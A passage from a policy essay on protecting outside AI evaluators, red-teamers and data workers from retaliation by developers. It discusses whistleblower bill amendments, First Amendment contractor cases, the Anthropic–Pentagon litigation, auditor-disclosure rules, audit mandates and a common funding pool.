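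Reinstatement works well for a researcher with an API account, because the developer can restore the account if it still offers the model version the researcher was studying. For a red-teamer, a reinstatement order may come too late to be useful. Under S. 1792, a whistleblower must generally give the Labor Department 180 days to decide before going to court. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A tester whom OpenAI had removed from the GPT-5.5 tests could have missed the testing of both models before reaching a judge.

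Restoring a tester's early access to a model makes little sense once the model is on sale. The bill allows "any other appropriate remedy", so a court could order the developer to include the tester in its next round of testing. But the developer would still decide what to test and how much to show each person. It could comply by giving the tester an hour with a nearly finished model.

Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. The borrowed airline procedure partly achieves this by allowing the Labor Department to order reinstatement at that stage, before a full hearing. Reinstatement would help most if the department ordered it while testing was still under way. It would not have helped Sama's annotators, even if the law had covered them, because their employer is now in liquidation and has no jobs to give back.

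### When the client is a government

An outsider who works for an American public body has a protection that a private developer's contractors lack. The First Amendment limits governments' power to punish speech, and the Supreme Court extended this protection to independent contractors in two 1996 cases.

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, Keen Umbehr, a rubbish haulier, had repeatedly criticised the board of Wabaunsee County, Kansas, which then voted to end his contract or prevent its automatic renewal. The court held that a government generally can't end a contractor's work in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern, although judges must give some weight to the government's interests as a customer. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, the court ruled that a towing company could sue an Illinois city that had removed it from its rota after the owner refused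 to contribute to the mayor's campaign and supported an opponent.

That rota resembles a standing pool of red-teamers, because a place on it guaranteed no particular job. A red-teamer removed from such a pool for criticising the organisation that ran it in the press could rely on *O'Hare* if that organisation were a public AI testing body in the United States, but not if it were OpenAI.

This protection has limits even against a government. In *Umbehr* the court did not decide whether someone bidding for a first contract could sue. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) it held that the First Amendment does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their duties. If courts applied that rule to contractors, an evaluator could lose protection for a critical report the government hired them to write, but keep it for a newspaper article on the same subject.

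### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most prominent current case reverses the usual roles, because the contractor that lost its work is an AI developer. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the refusal on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

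On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She held that the speech was a substantial motivating factor, so the government had to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not only that it could have.

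The government said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that despite the company's years of advocacy, it had acted only after the refusal. Lin answered that the disputed restrictions had applied for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. She also pointed to the official memorandum justifying the designation, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

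The government also raised a concern about trust, arguing in its written case that Anthropic might hide a vulnerability in a future version of its model. At a July hearing its lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin noted that the department tests each model before using it, and that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once it is deployed. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but held that this did not justify a permanent government-wide ban or a boycott by private contractors.

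The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about motive on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. The department had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the talks failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from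 Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Katsas reasoned that the company's advocacy was not the cause of the decision because the government had long tolerated it, and Lin reasoned the same way about the restrictions. The timing can't show who was right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a final refusal and a public criticism. The memorandum is better evidence because it gives the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the decision. The government had to file its reasons in court, but a contractor dropped by a private developer would rarely see such a document.

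The rulings also differ because the judges were reviewing different measures. The Washington case concerned a separate rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute before her, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin was also reviewing Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to buy anything at all from Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal of the government's terms explains that order less easily than it would explain a decision by the government to stop buying from Anthropic itself.

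The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the free speech question. In her view, the statute was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's injunction is permanent, and she refused the government even a short delay, according to the law firm Jones Walker. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors'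 work for it, but Lin's order blocks the wider bans.

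## Rules that would limit a firm's freedom to cut off outsiders

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because the First Amendment restrains governments, but no similar rule restrains a private AI developer that drops a critic. Several groups have proposed such rules, though none of the proposals would reliably stop all four of the main ways a developer can cut off an outsider: ending a contract, blacklisting, closing an account, and not inviting the person or organisation back.

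### Changing who can sue and what they must prove

The amendments to S. 1792 that Gitau and colleagues drafted in July 2026 would protect anyone to whom an employer has granted access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. This would cover unpaid testers and organisations, so METR or Apollo could bring a claim in its own name. The amendments would also widen "employer" to include any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer through a written contract, so a developer could no longer avoid liability by getting a vendor to remove an employee who had spoken up.

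Whether an outsider qualifies would depend largely on the written agreement. A red-teamer who had signed OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement would qualify, but it is unclear whether Labenz signed anything. Southen would not qualify, because Midjourney offered its image generator to the public. Neither would any other researcher who tests a released model through an ordinary account.

A Sama annotator in Nairobi would probably still have no claim under the amendments, because none of them extends the bill to people working abroad. The amendments might otherwise help Sama's annotators. Meta might count as an employer because its contract with Sama let it influence their work. The amendments would also protect someone who went to the press in the reasonable belief that official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation.

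Under a rule that Gitau and colleagues took from a California law, if an employer took a prohibited action within 90 days of a protected disclosure, a court would presume that the disclosure was the reason unless the employer rebutted this. The bill already puts a heavy burden on the company once the whistleblower has shown that the report contributed to the harm, so the presumption would only spare the whistleblower from having to show that first. This matters more to outsiders than to employees, because outsiders often can't show that the person who dropped them knew about the report.

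Sama issued redundancy notices less than seven weeks after the newspapers' story, within the 90 days. It left content moderation in 2023, about eleven months after TIME's article, so the presumption would not have applied. A developer could also avoid the presumption by waiting until the 91st day. The presumption may not help someone who isn't invited back either, because it applies when an employer "takes any action", and leaving a name off a list is hard to date and might not count as an action.

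Gitau and colleagues also want faster relief. They would let outsiders go straight to federal court where the Labor Department's complaint process doesn't suit their position. They would model early court orders on a California provision under which the state's Labor Commissioner requests the order. A tester would therefore need a government agency to act within the few weeks that a test usually lasts.

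Another amendment would forbid non-disclosure agreements that people could reasonably read as restricting protected reports, even if the company never enforced them. This ban could help outsiders more than any change to the remedies, since many keep quiet because of agreements they have signed.

### Writing protection into the contract

Without waiting for Congress, a developer could agree to contract terms that protect outsiders from retaliation. At present, if a contract clearly lets the developer end the work, a claim that it did so in retaliation usually fails. If the contract also barred the developer from ending or reducing the work because of a finding or a good-faith report, dropping a critic for that reason would be a breach. Normally only the parties can enforce a contract, so an agreement between a developer and a vendor would have to state that the vendor's employees can enforce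 this protection.

Longer notice would give a vendor time to find other work for its staff. Written reasons would be useful mainly because they record the developer's explanation at the time of the decision, making it harder to change later. If Meta had been required to tell Sama in writing which standards Sama had missed, there would now be a document to compare with Sama's audits. A 2019 EU regulation gave traders on online marketplaces 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before a platform closed their account, with exceptions for urgent cases. AI developers could offer similar terms to researchers with API accounts, perhaps as part of a technical safe harbor.

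An appeal does little good if the team that made the decision also hears the appeal. Kalkar and colleagues propose an impartial arbitration authority that would make binding decisions in disputes between developers and evaluators over access to information. If the developer objected to a request, it would have to suggest an alternative, and the authority would decide whether the alternative was good enough. Their proposal covers access during an evaluation, but a contract could also let the same arbitrator rule on early termination.

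A fixed term would protect an evaluator for longer. In the earlier model of an evaluator's incentives, all future releases were together worth 4A (four times the value of access to one release), so a one-in-four chance of losing them cost the evaluator A. Suppose a contract guarantees a place at the next two releases. The evaluator can then lose only the later ones, which are worth:

d³A / (1 − d) = 0.512A / 0.2 = 2.56A

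The evaluator's expected loss from publishing criticism falls from A to 0.64A. But this protection declines over the term. At the last release, the evaluator has no guaranteed places left, so the expected loss returns to A. A single non-renewable term avoids this problem because the evaluator has no further invitation to lose, but the developer then has to train a new evaluator each time.

None of these terms would stop a manager from warning another firm about a critic unless the contract also forbade that.

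### The evaluators' own standards

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 set five conditions for credible embedded assessments: independence of the evaluators, a range of viewpoints and expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. The retaliation condition includes reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report.

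The letter is not binding. Its signatories acted in a personal capacity, and it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. It covers only evaluators embedded in a company, so it would not help data workers or researchers with ordinary accounts. Guaranteed funding would let a dropped evaluator keep paying its staff, but the staff would still lose access to the developer's systems.

The letter gives AEF-1 as an example of terms that could become standard. AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations, dated December 2025 on Transluce's *Governance* page. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have started to use it. According to Adan and colleagues, it requires that evaluators get enough technical access, computing power and time, and leaves them in charge of the scope, methods and presentation of results.

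Evaluators complete the AEF-1 checklist only for evaluations that have taken place, so it does not record when a developer decides not to invite an evaluator. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with developers using future access to influence current work. One of its conditions is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An evaluator could truthfully say that this condition was met even if it badly wanted to be invited back the next year.

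The checklist also asks whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer, but not whether they hope to. Bak-Coleman points to METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which the answer on simultaneous employment was "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The prospect of a job can influence a report as much as the fear of losing access. The Forum could partly address this by asking evaluators to disclose any talks about future work for themselves or their organisation.

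### How companies replace their auditors

Financial auditors have a similar problem, since the company whose accounts they check usually pays them and can replace them. American and European lawmakers have responded differently.

A US public company that changes its auditor must report the change within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules, lists what the report must contain. The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the decision. It must disclose any adverse or qualified opinion from the past two years. It must also describe any disagreement from that period, even if resolved, that the auditor would have mentioned in its report had it remained unresolved.

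The company then shows the auditor what it has written and asks for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees. The company must publish this letter too, normally within ten business days. So the company can dismiss its auditor for any reason without saying why, but it can't easily hide a disagreement with the auditor.

Under Article 38 of the EU's audit directive, a company may dismiss an auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a difference of opinion about accounting treatment or audit procedures. If the auditor leaves early, the company and the auditor must both explain why to the authority that oversees auditors. But the rule protects an auditor only during its term of appointment, so a company can wait for the term to end and choose someone else. British law covers part of that gap by requiring the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer to give its reasons whenever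 it leaves office, including when its term runs out.

There is little direct evidence on whether disclosure deters companies from switching auditors. The American rules have applied to public companies generally since the 1970s, so there is no obvious comparison group. *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) found that US companies were more likely to change auditor after a qualified opinion, although they already had to report the change. Switching did not generally get them a better opinion the following year. However, *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) estimated the opinion each British company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching, and concluded that companies did obtain better opinions by choosing whether to switch.

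Disclosure doesn't prevent companies from replacing critical auditors, though it may make some companies hesitate. Smith and Nichols (1982) found that the stock market reacted badly when companies disclosed a disagreement with a departing auditor. A developer with no publicly traded shares would not face that reaction.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron had no reason to replace Andersen as long as the auditor went along with the company, so there was no change of auditor to disclose.

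### A departure notice for AI evaluators

A similar notice could cover AI evaluators, but it would need a different trigger. A company must always have an auditor, so it is obvious when one leaves. AI evaluators often work on one release at a time, and nothing formally ends when a developer doesn't invite them back. The table adapts the American rule to deal with this.

| Subject | US notice about an auditor | Equivalent for an AI evaluator |
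|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The auditor resigns, declines to continue or is dismissed | An engagement ends early, or the developer releases a major model without an evaluator that examined the previous one |
| Deadline | Four business days | Four business days after the ending or the release |
| Decision-maker | Whether the board or audit committee approved | The same, and whether the people who decided were responsible for the work the evaluator criticised |
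| Earlier criticism | Adverse or qualified opinions in the past two years | Unfavourable conclusions in the past two years, with secrets removed |
| Disagreements | Accounting, disclosure and the scope of the audit | Methods, access, redactions and the seriousness of findings |
| Reason | Not required | Required, and specific enough to check |
| Successor | Whether the old auditor may discuss any disagreement with the new one | The same, and how the new evaluator's access compares |
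| Reply | A published letter from the auditor | A published letter, despite any non-disclosure agreement, except for specified secrets |

If Apollo is missing from OpenAI's next group of assessors, the public would learn from a notice like this which side declined. The notice could also show whether a developer had kept a critic but reduced its access.

The notice would work less well for individual red-teamers, because many would not want a developer to announce that it had dropped them. The developer could instead publish the share of testers it invited back, with a separate figure for those who had reported serious problems.

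### Audit mandates in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. A developer could replace a critical auditor every year, but it couldn't go without one, so the next firm would have a chance to find the same problem.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditor must also be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. Someone will have to decide what financial independence means when the developer pays for the audit. A strict reading might exclude firms that earn most of their income from one developer, which have the most to lose by criticising it.

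California's SB 813, adopted in September 2026, creates an official designation for independent verification organisations. An evaluator can earn it by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use a designated evaluator, or any evaluator, so the law doesn't stop a developer from dropping one. It might make this easier by giving the developer more credible replacements to choose from.

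Some laws would also increase the rewards for a favourable report. Under a pilot scheme in Connecticut, companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

Congress is considering stronger mandates. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require assessments every six months from organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. A separate discussion draft would give such organisations immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That immunity would address the retaliatory litigation mentioned in the Forum's letter, but developers could still deny an evaluator future work.

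A mandate for outside evaluation would protect critics better if a regulator could choose the evaluator. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can already order a financial firm to pay for an independent review and can appoint the reviewer.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Letting a separate body select and pay the evaluators would also limit the developer's choice. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, $19 billion to $100 billion, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They also want a protected channel for reporting interference, sanctions for companies that retaliate, and regular rotation of evaluators.

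Their fund would begin as an industry initiative, so a company that disliked its evaluators could presumably stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory by law and give neither companies nor evaluators a role in running the fund. They compare the current arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

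Meta voluntarily limited its power to remove members of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and a board member's contract can't end without the consent of trustees who serve fixed terms. Meta therefore can't remove an individual critic on its own, although the board as a whole still depends on further payments from the company.

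Money doesn't guarantee access, because a developer could accept the evaluator that the fund sends and then show it very little. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information.

A single fund also creates a risk of blacklisting. At present, an evaluator that OpenAI drops may still find work at Anthropic. If one administrator assigned all the work, an unfavourable note in its files could shut an evaluator out of the whole industry. Published selection criteria and a right to appeal would reduce that risk.

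The next table compares the proposals. Its entries are judgements about each proposal as its supporters describe it.

| Proposal | Ending a contract | Blacklisting | Closing an account | Not inviting back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendments to S. 1792 | Yes, for most outsiders in the US | Partly | Only for early access under a written agreement | Unclear |
| Better contract terms | Yes, for people who can enforce them | Only if the contract forbids warnings | Yes, if the standard terms include them | Only during a fixed term |
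| The Forum's letter | Embedded evaluators, if companies comply | Embedded evaluators, if companies comply | No | Embedded evaluators, if companies comply |
| AEF-1 | No | No | No | No |
| Departure notice | Reveals it, for evaluators | No | No | Reveals it, for evaluators |
| SB 315 and SB 813 | No | No | No | No |
| Compulsory fund that assigns work | Yes, for evaluators | Could make it worse | No | Yes, for evaluators |

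Data workers gain least from these proposals. Most of the recent ones concern evaluators, and better contract terms would reach the staff of a vendor like Sama only if both the AI developer and the vendor wanted them to.

### The case against these rules

Developers would object that they sometimes have to remove people immediately. An embedded evaluator who copies model weights could do enormous damage if the developer had to give 30 days' notice before removing them. The rules can let a developer suspend access at once and explain afterwards. Charnock and colleagues suggest other precautions, such as vetting evaluators, supervising them and limiting what they can take off the premises. Restoring a suspected leaker's login while the case continued would be riskier, so a court could instead order the developer to preserve its records and keep a place open in the next round.

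Companies also want to choose their own suppliers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves that judgement to the companies. A ban on retaliation would rule out only one reason for dropping a supplier. Meta could still leave Sama over price or poor work, but it would need records to support that reason, and keeping them would cost a large company little.

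A more serious worry is that job security would entrench weak evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share people and funders and are close to the industry. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with developers' own staff. Protecting this group from replacement could keep out newcomers with different views. Single fixed terms would limit that risk, as would quality reviews by a body that can remove evaluators for bad work but not for unwelcome conclusions.

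The 90-day presumption would probably attract some opportunistic claims. A contractor who expects to lose an engagement could file a report first and then blame the loss on the report. Congress could exclude reports made after the developer announced that it would end the engagement, and a developer could rebut the presumption with a dated record of its plans. The millions of people whose ordinary accounts Anthropic has banned could not sue under the amendments, because they had no agreement giving them access to a non-public system.

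The hardest objection to answer is that developers would offer less access if they could not easily withdraw it. Most of this access is voluntary, so a company that risks a lawsuit whenever it stops working with an evaluator might invite fewer evaluators or give them narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments may have little value if evaluators lack the access they need.

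Employment law offers some evidence on how much such rules might reduce evaluators' access. In *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), Autor, Donohue and Schwab studied the effect of American state court rulings that made it easier for dismissed workers to sue. Employment fell by roughly 1% to 2% where courts began to enforce implied promises of job security. They found no robust effect where courts only forbade dismissals that went against public policy, the closer parallel to a ban on retaliation. The effect on access could be larger, because employers need workers but a developer can release a model without inviting any evaluator.

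The risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators is smallest where the law requires an evaluation, because the developer can't respond by refusing everyone. Where access is voluntary, requiring developers to explain evaluators' departures is safer than restricting dismissals. But a badly drafted disclosure rule could also discourage invitations, because a developer that had never admitted an evaluator would have no departures to explain. The rule should therefore require a statement at every major release, even if it only says that no outsider examined the model.
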